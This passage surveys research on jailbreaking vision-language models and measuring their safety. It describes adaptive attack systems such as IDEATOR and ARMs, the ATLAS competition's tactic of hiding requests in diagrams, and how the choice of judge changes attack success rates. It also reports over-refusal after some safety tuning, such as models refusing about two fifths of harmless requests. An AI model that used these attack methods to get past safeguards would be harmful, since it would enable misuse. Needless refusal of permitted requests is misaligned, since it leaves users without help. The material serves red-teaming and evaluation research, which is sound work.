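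In *IDEATOR*, Wang, Li and colleagues built VLJailbreakBench from the results of an automated attack. Gemini wrote 920 requests on 12 topics, all meant to be harmful, and other models filtered out four that were harmless. The easier part of the set has one attack for each remaining request, and the harder part has up to three, for a total of 3,654 attacks.

| Test set | Size | Kind | Main skill involved | Origin of the link to that skill |
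|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 1,680 questions, 5,040 pairs | Adversarial | Reading text in images | Builders' hypothesis about connector training |
| JailBreakV-28K | 2,000 requests, 28,000 pairs | Adversarial | None for most cases; the typed text does the work | General design of VLMs |
| VLJailbreakBench | 916 requests, 3,654 pairs | Adversarial | Interpreting a scene together with text | Reader's inference |
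| MIS | 510 items in the test part | Plain | Combining several images | Reader's inference |
| SIUO | 167 items | Plain | Combining a picture with a question | Reader's inference |
| MemeSafetyBench | 390 items in the smaller version | Plain | Cultural knowledge | Reader's inference |

Adversarial sets aren't necessarily harder than plain ones. GPT-5.2 gave safe answers to about 97% of the adversarial items and 92% of the plain ones, perhaps because a familiar trick is easier to recognise than a hateful joke. A finer classification than adversarial and plain may be more useful. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) labels each item by the severity of the harm and by how well the text and the image each conceal it.

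### Tests that a model proposes and revises

In adaptive testing, a model acts as the attacker and learns from failed attempts. In IDEATOR, an attacking VLM receives a harmful goal and writes a text and an image description. An image generator creates the image, and the target model responds to the image and text together. The attacker reads the response, analyzes why the attempt failed, and either revises it or starts over with a different idea. The target does not see earlier attempts.

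IDEATOR tested this on 100 goals with MiniGPT-4 as the target. With one attempt per goal, the success rate was 45%. With seven separate ideas and three versions of each, it rose to 94%.

Much of the increase comes from having more tries rather than from what the attacker learns from failure. Three successive versions of one idea succeeded on 68% of the goals, while three unrelated ideas succeeded on 64%, a difference of four goals out of 100. Some goals also remained hard. If every new idea had an independent 45% chance, at least one of seven would succeed about 98% of the time (1 − 0.55⁷), but the actual rate was 85%.

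ARMs is a more elaborate system. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMS*, presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Its input is either a specific harmful request or only the definition of a risk, such as a practice that the EU AI Act prohibits. Given a definition, language models write sample requests and filter them for variety. The process for each request is as follows:

1. The attacking agent, based on GPT-4o, searches a memory of earlier successes for similar cases.
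2. It chooses from 17 attack strategies, often combining several, and produces a text and an image.
3. The target model answers, and a judge scores how harmful the answer is.
4. If the score is too low, the agent uses the judge's feedback to revise the attack.
5. The process stops when an attack succeeds or after 30 turns.

Automated attackers tend to find one trick that works and repeat it. ARMs counteracts this by filing its successes by risk and by strategy, and by sometimes ignoring its memory altogether. The probability that it does so for request number $i$ is

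$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon_{\min} + (\epsilon_{\max} - \epsilon_{\min})\,e^{-\lambda(i-1)}.$$

The exploration rate starts at $\epsilon_{\max}$ and falls towards $\epsilon_{\min}$ at a speed set by $\lambda$, so the agent mostly explores early in a run and later mostly builds on what has worked. The agent's attacks scored 0.423 on a CLIP-based measure of variety, compared with 0.216 for X-Teaming, a text-only adaptive attack.

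The ARMs team tested its attack on Claude 4 Sonnet with 60 requests from StrongReject, a public collection. The average harm score was 0.0% for typed requests without any attack, 57.7% for X-Teaming and 93.3% for ARMs. These averages are not shares of successful attacks, because partly harmful answers also raise them. Three of the six evaluations were based on regulations or industry standards, and in those three an attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the answer the top score.

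The team also tested whether ARMs does more than pick the right strategy from its list. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trying every strategy on every request and keeping the best result scored 84.0%, while ARMs scored 95.2%, so combining and revising the strategies helped. But removing the attacking agent's vision lowered the score by only 3.1 points, while preventing it from reasoning lowered it by 12.3.

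### OpenRT and ATLAS 2025

In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) released a framework for running many attacks under the same conditions. It has separate components for the target model, the requests, the attack, the judge and the calculation of results, and a sixth that coordinates them, so a tester can replace one without changing the others. The framework includes 37 attacks, and the team tested 20 models, ten of which accept images. The attacks' average success rate across all models was 49.14%.

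OpenRT's results only partly support its conclusion that visual inputs frequently get past safeguards designed for text. On the ten models with vision, the nine image attacks in the results succeeded 39% of the time on average, compared with 45% for the 26 text attacks. The two best adaptive attacks, EvoSynth and X-Teaming, used no images.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception. Image attacks succeeded against it 19% of the time, compared with 11% for text attacks. The most successful attack of all was an image attack that worked 75.0% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 4.5% of the time against GPT-5.2. Testing Claude Haiku 4.5 with text alone would have missed this weakness, and a tester who had read only the GPT-5.2 result might have dropped the attack as useless.

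People can adapt too, and the ATLAS 2025 competition shows how well their methods carry over to new conditions. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the Limits of Safety*, describe its two phases. In the first, 86 teams attacked two open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, with full access to the weights. They had to write a text and an image for each of 180 harmful requests. The organisers took these requests from *SafeBench* (2024), a test set whose developers had criticised older ones for the quality of their requests and the reliability of their judging. (An unrelated set of 500 questions from 2023 has the same name.)

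The best 20 teams went on to the second phase, which had new requests in six harder categories and a third target model that the teams could query only as a black box. An AI judge counted an attack as successful if the answer was harmful and on the topic of the original request. The final score was the average success rate over the three models.

| Team | Phase I score | Phase I rank | Phase II score | Phase II rank |
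|---|---|---|---|---|
| team_palm17 | 96.95 | 1 | 66.22 | 9 |
| team_smarttack | 95.56 | 2 | 80.89 | 6 |
| Renaissance | 94.17 | 3 | 66.67 | 8 |
| SuperIdol'smile | 85.28 | 6 | 89.33 | 2 |
| MR-CAS | 81.11 | 9 | 89.11 | 3 |
| You are the challenger | 66.67 | 15 | 93.56 | 1 |

None of the first phase's top three stayed in the top five. It isn't clear whether the new requests or the hidden model caused this, because both changed at once. If the first-phase winner had kept its score on the two open models, a score of about 5% on the hidden one would explain its final result.

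The eventual winners hid requests in diagrams. They attributed their improvement to moving some of the attack's wording from the image into the typed text, which the models understood better. If they are right, the models' limited skill at reading images had made the earlier version of the attack less effective.

### How fixed sets age

The main objection to fixed test sets is that they stay the same while models change. An attack that was new in 2023 may be well known by 2026, and a developer may have trained on the test questions, either deliberately or because they were on the web.

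The OpenRT results show that some old methods have become much weaker. Across the ten models with vision, the image method behind MM-SafetyBench succeeded 11% of the time on average, compared with 77% for IDEATOR. Part of the gap arises because IDEATOR, unlike the older method, can make repeated attempts. Even so, a developer that tested only with the older method would get a very reassuring result.

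The ARMs team tested what can happen when a public test set enters the training data. They fine-tuned InternVL3-38B, an open VLM, on ordinary data alone, on ordinary data plus safety examples from JailBreakV, and on ordinary data plus safety examples from their own collection, ARMs-Bench. They then attacked each version with X-Teaming and ARMs, the adaptive attacks described above, and with SI-Attack, which is simpler.

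| Attack score on StrongReject, % | SI-Attack | X-Teaming | ARMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data alone | 66.5 | 80.8 | 95.0 |
| With JailBreakV | 20.6 | 86.5 | 98.0 |
| With ARMs-Bench | 0.0 | 17.3 | 69.6 |

Training on JailBreakV cut SI-Attack's score by more than two thirds, but the adaptive attacks did slightly better than before. The pattern makes sense because the team started SI-Attack from a type of image that JailBreakV also contains. A tester who used only familiar attacks would have concluded that the model had become much safer. Outsiders can check Apertus 1.5 for this kind of overlap, but they can seldom do so for a commercial model.

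Adaptive tests have less of this problem because they generate new attacks for each model, but they take a lot of compute. In the OpenRT team's tests against GPT-5.2, the iterative attack GPTFuzzer used 9.44 million text tokens and 9,705 calls, while several simple attacks used fewer than 200,000 tokens. GPTFuzzer succeeded only 11% of the time, so using more tokens doesn't guarantee a strong test. Image attacks also require generating images, which Ma and colleagues found so slow and unstable that they left adaptive image attacks out of their evaluation.

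The results are also hard to compare. If ARMs breaks one model on the second turn and another on the 29th, both count as failures, although the second took far more effort. Scores also depend on the attacking model. When Qwen3-235B replaced GPT-4o as the attacker, the ARMs score on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 95.2% to 80.6%, although the target was no safer. The choice of judge can affect scores even more. In one of the regulation-based tests, replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini as the judge raised the success rate from 76.9% to 100%.

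An adaptive attack also uses its judge's scores as a guide, so it may find answers that the judge overrates instead of answers that would help a criminal. A second judge outside the loop, or a person who reads a sample of the successes, would catch some of these.

The ARMs team acknowledges that attacks tailored to each model make comparison difficult, so they selected a fixed set of 1,020 examples from about 30,000, with 20 for each of 51 kinds of risk, to test every model the same way. VLJailbreakBench also uses a fixed set. Its builders developed the harder part by attacking GPT-4o mini, which then had the highest attack success rate of the 11 models they tested. The set may therefore be somewhat unfair to that model, though two others came within a percentage point of it.

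The rate for GPT-4o mini was also only 72%, even though the builders had selected attacks that had already worked on it. The model may have given different answers the second time, its developer may have updated it, or the judge may have been stricter. An attack that succeeded once may not succeed again, so a tester should run each frozen attack several times before comparing two models. A frozen set also starts to become outdated as soon as its builders publish it.

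## What documented safety training predicts about image inputs

A report that describes safety tuning only on text, or none at all, suggests that the model may refuse less reliably when the harmful content is in an image. This prediction applies to Kimi K2.5, which was fine-tuned without images, and to the smaller Qwen3-VL models, which were distilled on text alone. Even if the report is complete, the prediction holds only if refusals learned from text weaken when the harmful content is visual, which researchers have studied in some detail.

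### Why refusals might or might not carry over

Safety tuning changes how a language model responds to the vectors in its training examples. If those examples were all text, every vector came from the model's vocabulary. A photograph of a weapon enters through the connector as vectors that match no word, and text-only safety tuning never linked them to a refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) cites earlier failure analyses that support this argument, in which the internal vectors derived from images fell outside the region where the language model's safety mechanism activates.

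The argument against a gap is that the connector is meant to make images usable by a language model, so a photograph of a bomb and the word "bomb" may produce similar internal vectors after several layers of processing. If refusals depend on that shared concept, safety tuning on text also protects against harmful images.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether the concept is shared. Using text alone, they took the model's average internal vector for prompts it refused and subtracted the average for prompts it accepted:

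$$d = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{accepted}}$$

Researchers used text to find a direction $d$, called a refusal direction, in models' internal vectors. They then asked three open models to caption safe and unsafe images, and amplified the part of each internal vector that lay along $d$. In the vast majority of layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the direction learned from text carries over to images.

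It carries over imperfectly, though. At one layer of Gemma 3, the amplified model refused 96.4% of the safe images. D'Incà and colleagues found that image inputs pointed towards refusal whatever they showed. When they subtracted the average vector of randomly coloured images, which have no content, the safe and unsafe images separated much better.

So both arguments are partly right. Images produce unusual vectors, but the models still represent the danger in a form that text can help find. The unmodified models seem to use this information poorly. The full method, which requires no unsafe images, increased refusals of video jailbreaks on Qwen3-VL by 59.4%.

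### The same harmful aims in words and in pictures

The most direct evidence comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*. They presented 472 harmful aims to ten open VLMs in several forms, and GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal. Some versions stated the harmful request in the typed text, while others conveyed it only through the image, with a neutral text instruction to list the steps of the activity shown.

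| Refused, % | Typed request | Typed request and harmful picture | Neutral text, request written in image | Neutral text, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 94.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 61.7 | 10.4 |
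| Average of all ten models | 92.6 | 90.9 | 87.5 | 65.3 |

Adding a harmful picture to a typed request made little difference to refusals on average. Moving the words into the image lowered refusals by about 5 points, and replacing the words with a picture lowered them by 27. A tester should therefore expect a model to refuse most of the same requests when they are written in an image, at least in English, but far fewer when the harm is shown only in a picture.

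The drop for pictures probably overstates the weakness. The aim is explicit in a typed request but may be unclear in a photograph, so a model that lists the steps of an innocent activity may not have recognised the danger. Li and colleagues also kept only aims that at least eight of the ten models had refused as plain text. This selection favours the results for typed requests and could account for some of the 5-point difference for written requests.

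In each model, they also found between 48 and 130 neurons, less than 0.01% of the total, whose activity drove refusals of harmful text. Setting these neurons to their average value for safe requests lowered refusals by 43 points on average for typed harmful requests and by about 20 points when the harm was only in a picture. The drop for pictures is hard to explain unless text and images share part of the refusal mechanism. The same search using harmful images found at most nine neurons per model, and switching them off had no consistent effect on new images.

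### Safety lost during image training

A report that describes no safety tuning for the VLM raises a different concern, because the language model inside it may have been safety-tuned earlier. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that training survives by sending the same text-only requests to several VLMs and to the language models they were built from.

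The vision-language models refused unsafe requests less often than the language models they were built on. On the unsafe questions in XSTest, Vicuna 7B failed to refuse 9.5% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5 7B, which is built on it, failed 26.5% of the time. On AdvBench, the rate rose from 0% for Llama 2 Chat to 19% for MiniGPT-v2. Responses counted as failures if they contained no standard refusal phrase, so these rates may overstate the harm.

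Part of the cause was harmful material in the training data. An automatic classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data, and Zong and colleagues retrained the model without them. The 7-billion-parameter version still failed on 22.5% of the XSTest questions, so removing the examples had reversed less than a quarter of the increase. It worked better on the 13-billion-parameter version, where the failure rate had risen from 5.5% to 10% and fell back to 6.5%. The Qwen3-VL report describes a similar step, discarding harmful pairs, but these results suggest that this may not be enough to preserve refusals.

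All of these losses appeared on typed requests. If a developer skipped safety tuning after image training, the model may be equally less safe on text and images. A tester who tries only images would find the failures and could wrongly attribute them to the images.

To restore safety, Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 requests and answers. Each safe image came with both a harmless and a harmful request, so a model couldn't learn to refuse based on the image alone. Fine-tuning on this set greatly reduced the success of several black-box attacks, in many cases to nearly zero, with little or no loss of helpfulness.

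The VLGuard dataset has held up less well than the diagnosis. *One Model, Two Modes* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three recent models on it. On Qwen3.5-4B, the share of hard harmful inputs that the model handled safely in both modes, with and without written reasoning, rose from 40.5% to 91.7%. But the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests that it answered in both modes fell from 86.5% to 3.7%. Zong and colleagues had warned that training on VLGuard alone could cause excessive refusals, and advised mixing in ordinary examples. If a technical report says only that a model was "fine-tuned on VLGuard", the result could therefore be good, or the model could refuse almost anything that looks suspicious.

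Later datasets are used to train models on comparisons between answers. SPA-VL, a large safety preference dataset for VLMs from 2025, includes a better and a worse answer to each request, while VLGuard provides one answer to imitate. SPA-VL is still in use: Wang and colleagues took some of their training requests from it, though they used a different training method.

### Text-only training tested on images

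Outsiders don't know the full training history of the models discussed so far. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner test in *SEA-Guard* because they report exactly what training they added. They fine-tuned three VLMs to classify requests and responses as safe or harmful, using text-only data with 870,000 examples for each of eight languages used in Southeast Asia. They then tested the classifiers on English benchmarks that combine text with images.

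The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which measure how well a classifier ranks harmful items above safe ones. A perfect ranking scores 100, and guessing scores about 50 if half the items are harmful. The largest SEA-Guard model started from Gemma 3 12B, so the difference between the columns is the effect of the added training.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B | SEA-Guard-12B |
|---|---|---|
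| VSCBench | 62.9 | 71.3 |
| VLGuard, requests | 77.4 | 81.0 |
| VLGuard, responses | 65.7 | 67.1 |
| MSSBench chat, requests | 50.1 | 51.8 |
| MSSBench chat, responses | 70.0 | 71.6 |
| MSSBench household tasks, requests | 51.0 | 53.1 |
| MSSBench household tasks, responses | 53.9 | 59.6 |

Every score rose, so text-only supervision carried over to images, which Tasawong and colleagues describe as an emergent ability. The gains varied a lot, however. On MSSBench, where the visual context can make a request unsafe, all three SEA-Guard models scored only 51 to 52 on chat requests. Text training seems to have helped little when the danger depended on the image.

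The result also applies only indirectly to chatbots. SEA-Guard is a system-level safeguard that only judges content, while a chat model has to notice the danger without being asked and then refuse. Few developers would use millions of text examples for safety tuning alone, and training on a smaller text set might transfer less to images.

### Where the harm is in the training examples

A report that mentions images in safety tuning may still predict little about how the model handles them. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, tested this on two mixture-of-experts models: a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, an older, smaller relative of Kimi K2.5. They fine-tuned three versions of each model on the same kind of data, image-text pairs sorted by where the harm lay. The target answers addressed the safety of the text in one version, the image in another and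 both in the third. Even the "text" version saw images throughout its tuning.

| Attack success rate, % | Harm in text only | Harm in image only | Harm only in combination | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, original | 15.0 | 84.5 | 50.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, text-focused | 15.0 | 89.0 | 49.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, image-focused | 18.5 | 86.0 | 50.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, both | 17.0 | 84.5 | 49.0 | 2.0 |
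| Kimi-VL, original | 74.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 3.0 |
| Kimi-VL, text-focused | 19.5 | 69.0 | 51.0 | 11.0 |
| Kimi-VL, image-focused | 82.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 1.5 |
| Kimi-VL, both | 10.5 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 |

The original Qwen3-VL failed far more often when only the image was unsafe than when only the text was. The requests differed between the two cases, so the results can't show how much it matters whether the unsafe content of a given request is in the image or the text. Yang and colleagues also scored answers mainly by string matching, which may count a careful description of an unsafe image as a failure.

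Text-focused tuning lowered the attack success rate on Kimi-VL by 54.5 percentage points when the harm was in the text and by 24 when it was in the image, so some of the protection carried over to images. Image-focused tuning made Kimi-VL slightly worse, although a reader of a technical report would expect it to help most with images. None of the three kinds of tuning changed Qwen3-VL much. The same description of safety tuning could therefore be accurate for both models and still lead a reader to expect the wrong result for one of them.

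Yang and colleagues then left the models unchanged and trained a small classifier on their router scores, the internal numbers that determine which parts of the network process each token. When only the image was harmful, the classifier cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL from 84.5% to 14.5%. When they left that category out of the classifier's training, the rate was 83.4%, almost as high as with no classifier. The remaining training examples paired every unsafe image with unsafe text, so the classifier could probably succeed by relying on the text. A chat model might also learn to rely on the text if its safety examples pair every harmful image with a harmful request.

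Lee and colleagues used SIUO, the set of harmless pictures with harmless questions, to examine harm that arises only from combining the two. They compared two ways of making Qwen2.5-VL-7B safer, Pragma-VL, which is an elaborate reinforcement learning method with about 123,000 annotated items, and plain fine-tuning on 1,400 synthetic examples. The synthetic examples pair each of 700 photographs with one benign question and one that the photograph makes dangerous.

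| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Safe answers on SIUO, % | Harmless requests refused, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.3 | 0.2 |
| Small fine-tuning set | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Pragma-VL, two versions | 59.9–61.1 | 41.0–42.3 |

According to Lee and colleagues, the harm in most of Pragma-VL's training data is explicit in the text, yet the model became much safer on combinations of image and text. This seems to be good evidence that training on explicit harm carries over, though part of the gain may be indiscriminate caution, since the model also refused about two fifths of harmless requests. The small set had the advantage of targeting exactly the kind of harm in the test. The content of safety examples seems to predict a benchmark score better than their number or the sophistication of the training method.

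The audit also tested how robust the training was by intervening in the models' internal processing to suppress refusals. The safe rate fell by 47 to 65 points across two models and three training methods, and it fell most after training on the small fine-tuning set. An intervention derived only from combined harm also weakened refusals of harmful text. This result, like the shared neurons that Li and colleagues found, suggests that the two kinds of refusal have a common basis.

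### Models that can think before answering

Many recent VLMs let the user choose between an immediate answer and a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. Wang and colleagues compared the two modes on the same harmful image-text inputs, using Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B. On the harder of their two test sets, which has 384 inputs, the attack success rate was 14.3 to 21.8 percentage points higher in thinking mode. Between 24.7% and 30.8% of inputs got a safe answer in one mode and an unsafe answer in the other. Inputs that failed only in thinking mode were about four to six times as common as inputs that failed only in immediate mode.

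These tests have no text-only version, so they don't show whether thinking is a particular problem for images. The comparison by Li and colleagues suggests it may be. Qwen3.5-9B refused 98.5% of typed requests with thinking and 99.6% without it. For harmful pictures with neutral text, it refused 50.8% with thinking and 93.4% without.

Wang and colleagues then trained both modes together on 4,000 examples, including 1,500 harmful requests and 1,500 harmless ones. The method rewards safe answers, penalises harmful reasoning and, when the immediate mode does better on an input, uses that mode's score as a reference for the thinking mode. The gap between the modes shrank to between 2.8 and 3.8 points, but the share of harmless requests answered in both modes also fell, by 4.9 to 7.6 points. On Qwen3.5-4B, training only the thinking mode gave a worse balance of safety and helpfulness than training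 both. If a report describes safety tuning without naming the mode, readers therefore cannot tell whether the tuning covered the mode that users will choose.

### A matched test of the prediction

A tester can measure the gap by giving a model the same requests in both forms and counting how many get different results. In a hypothetical test, a tester poses each of 400 harmful requests once as typed text and once with the key part in an image, and a judge who can't see which form was used labels the answers.

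| | Image version safe | Image version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Typed version safe | 340 | 30 |
| Typed version unsafe | 10 | 20 |

The model fails on 50 image versions (12.5%) and 30 typed versions (7.5%), a gap of 5 percentage points. The 20 requests that fail in both forms and the 340 that fail in neither don't affect the gap, which comes entirely from the other 40. If the form made no difference, those 40 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

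$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30-10)^2}{30+10} = 10, \qquad p \approx 0.002$$

A split this uneven would occur by chance about twice in a thousand such tests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 2 to 8 points, so the gap is probably real but could be small. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.02, because it ignores that both sets respond to the same requests.

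The tester also needs a third version, with the request typed in full beside an irrelevant picture, to separate the effect of adding any image from the effect of moving the request into the image. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of typed requests with no image and 95.6% with a blank image. The tester should also report how many images the model misread, as in other image tests.

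A gap of 5 points in one model is consistent with the prediction but doesn't establish that text-only safety tuning caused it. If a second model, whose report describes extensive safety tuning on images, failed on 28 requests only in image form and on 12 only as text, its gap would be 4 points, almost the same as the first model's despite the different tuning described. Testing the prediction requires many models of each kind, ideally of similar size and age. None of the studies above groups models by what their developers documented, so the evidence supports the mechanism behind the prediction much better than the prediction itself.

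Saved checkpoints, such as those of Apertus 1.5, allow a stronger test on a single model. A tester can run the 400 pairs on checkpoints from before and after safety tuning and see whether failures fall more on text than on images.

### What a report would have to disclose

A prediction is precise enough to test if it specifies which requests the model should fail on more often and by roughly how much. A statement like "We performed safety tuning on multimodal data" doesn't give enough detail for such a prediction. The most useful addition would be a count of safety examples grouped by whether the harm is in typed words, in words inside an image, in a depicted scene, or only in the combination of text and image.

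The total number of unsafe image-text pairs is a poor substitute for the number of unsafe images. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) generated pairs from captions that a language model had rewritten to be harmful, then labelled the text and the image separately. Both were unsafe in 52.3% of the pairs. In 30.5% only the text was unsafe, in 8.4% only the image was, and in 8.8% neither was. A developer who counted every pair as an unsafe image would overstate its image safety data by almost two thirds.

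The order of training also matters because image training can erode refusals that a language model already had. A report should state whether safety tuning came before or after image training, and whether the tuning updated the encoder and connector or only the language model. It should also give the number of harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, because without such examples a high refusal rate may only show that the model refuses too much.

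In a hypothetical example, a developer reports that it tuned a model for safety after all image training, with thinking switched off. The 20,000 harmful examples consisted of 15,000 typed requests, 4,000 requests written in an image, and 1,000 harmful scenes shown beside neutral text. A tester could then predict that the model would be slightly less safe with requests written in images than with typed ones, less safe still with depicted harm, and least safe with depicted harm when thinking is switched on. Testing 400 matched requests per condition would often be enough to show whether these predictions are wrong.

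## Why developers' and outsiders' safety figures differ

Developers and outsiders can publish different safety figures for similar models even if neither has made a mistake. In OpenAI's 2025 image tests, GPT-5 gave safe answers 96.8% to 100% of the time, depending on the category and version. In January 2026, Ma and colleagues published safe rates for the later GPT-5.2 ranging from 88.7% on internet memes to 98.5% on a set of jailbreaks. The two sources used different requests, and very likely different judges and safeguards, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a difference between the models.

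### One evaluation, two rankings

Ma and colleagues tested five VLMs on 8,138 adversarial prompts that combine text with images. Newer models have replaced all five, so the scores are a poor guide to today's products, but they show how much results depend on the method. The last column below pools all the prompts, weighting each equally.

| Safe answers, % | VLJailbreakBench, harder part (2,738) | JailBreakV-28K, small version (360) | MM-SafetyBench (5,040) | Average of the three sets | All prompts pooled |
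|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.54 | 98.33 | 94.84 | 97.24 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 60.57 | 86.17 | 89.94 | 78.89 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.61 | 74.32 | 90.38 | 75.44 | 80.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 45.65 | 76.04 | 85.32 | 68.34 | 71.6 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 41.72 | 55.56 | 78.75 | 58.68 | 65.3 |

(The published average for Grok 4.1 Fast looks like a slip, since its three rates average 69.0%.)

Ma and colleagues rank the models by their average score on the three sets, which puts Qwen3-VL 3.5 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the two larger sets, so Qwen3-VL's whole lead comes from the smallest set, which has 4% of the prompts. If every prompt counts equally, the two models differ by only about eight answers out of 8,138.

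The published lead of 3.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. If the prompts are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 5.6 points. A larger sample would probably confirm both the lead and the tie, because the two averages measure different things. Pooling isn't neutral either, because it gives 62% of the weight to MM-SafetyBench, a 2023 set whose method has since become much less effective. A company choosing between the two models would do better to weight the sets by the kinds of attack it expects.

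The choice of weights also affects Ma and colleagues' more general conclusion, stated in their abstract, that all models degrade substantially under attack in both text and vision-language tests. For vision, they compare the adversarial prompts with 4,852 plain harmful ones, most of them from USB-SafeBench, which sorts risks into detailed categories.

| Safe answers, % | Plain, average of sets | Adversarial, average of sets | Plain, pooled | Adversarial, pooled |
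|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 97.2 | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 83.3 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 75.4 | 81.5 | 80.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 68.0 | 68.3 | 64.2 | 71.6 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 72.0 | 58.7 | 66.6 | 65.3 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored higher on the adversarial sets than on the plain ones. Ma and colleagues called Grok's increase somewhat counterintuitive and attributed it to shallow safeguards. A simpler explanation is that the plain requests may be harder, since the two sets contain different requests. Pooling the prompts shrinks Doubao 1.8's fall from 13 points to about 1. To measure an attack's effect, a tester has to send the same requests with and without it.

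None of these attacks adapted to the model under test, yet Ma and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect GPT-5.2 to be safe against attacks that do. Their own text-only results give reason to doubt this. They applied 30 attacks to each of 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 54% of the time. At least one attack succeeded for 94 requests. Fixed templates mostly failed, but attacks that revised themselves over several turns kept working.

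Developers' tests can have a similar limitation. OpenAI checks that GPT-6 Astra still resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods and also runs new rounds of automated attacks. The check on old jailbreaks helps catch regressions, but an outsider with a new attack may get a much worse result from the same model.

### A judge from one of the developers

Ma and colleagues used Qwen3Guard to label the answers in all of the image tests. The Qwen team developed both this classifier and Qwen3-VL, one of the five models. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team built Qwen3Guard on Qwen3 language models and used other Qwen models to label much of its training data. The classifier might be lenient towards answers in a familiar style, or better at spotting harm in them. The published scores can't show which, if either, happened.

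The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard as a reward signal to make a small language model safer. It did not also use Qwen3Guard to score the result, because the model could have learned to satisfy that particular judge. It used two other judges instead, and their ratings differed considerably. With thinking off, a large Qwen3 model rated 86.5% of the trained model's answers as safe, while a classifier called WildGuard rated 98.1% as safe. Before training, the figures were 47.5% and 64.7%.

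Qwen3Guard's results can also vary with its settings. It labels answers safe, controversial or unsafe, and controversial answers count as unsafe in strict mode but safe in loose mode. Ma and colleagues don't specify in the main text of their report which mode or which of the three model sizes they used. The largest version has an average F1 score of 83.9 on English responses, where F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are unsafe with the share of unsafe answers that are flagged. Its scores on individual test sets range from about 70 to 94, even with the better mode chosen for each set.

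The judge may also not have seen the images. The Qwen Team describes Qwen3Guard as a text classifier. On SIUO, a judge given only the text "fry them for five minutes" can't detect that the mushrooms in the photograph are poisonous. All five models scored between 87% and 98% on SIUO, while Lee and colleagues found a safe rate of 26% for the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Much of the difference may be real, because that model is older and smaller, but a judge that couldn't see the photographs would produce the same pattern.

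In another odd result from the text-only tests, Qwen3Guard labelled 80.8% of GPT-5.2's answers as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so at least 26.5% were labelled both refusals and unsafe. Ma and colleagues explain that a model can begin by refusing and then give harmful content. This does happen, but to explain the result it would have to happen in more than a quarter of all answers. Having people read a sample of these answers could show whether Qwen3Guard was reacting to the harmful request rather than the reply.

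### How far judges disagree

*Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied four judges to the same answers: a search for refusal phrases, the safety classifier Llama Guard, and ChatGPT and GPT-4o, both with grading instructions. The table gives simple averages over ten categories of harmful requests written inside images, from the 2023 test set SafeBench.

| Successful attacks, % | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
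|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | 25.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama Guard | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| ChatGPT | 9.2 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 24.0 |

All four judges rated GPT-4o less safe than GPT-4V on these images, which makes the ranking fairly credible. But the attack success rates varied with the judge. From the same answers, a developer could truthfully report that 6.6% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, and an outsider could truthfully report 49.6%. Ying and colleagues trust the GPT-4o judge most because it is given the request as well as the answer. Some of the answers it graded were GPT-4o's own, though there is no sign that it graded them leniently.

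Such gaps can arise from the choice of judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models used as judges mostly raised fewer false alarms, but they found only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. For every 100 harmful answers in the set, the classifier flagged about 117 answers, harmful or not, while the least sensitive chat model flagged 6 or 7.

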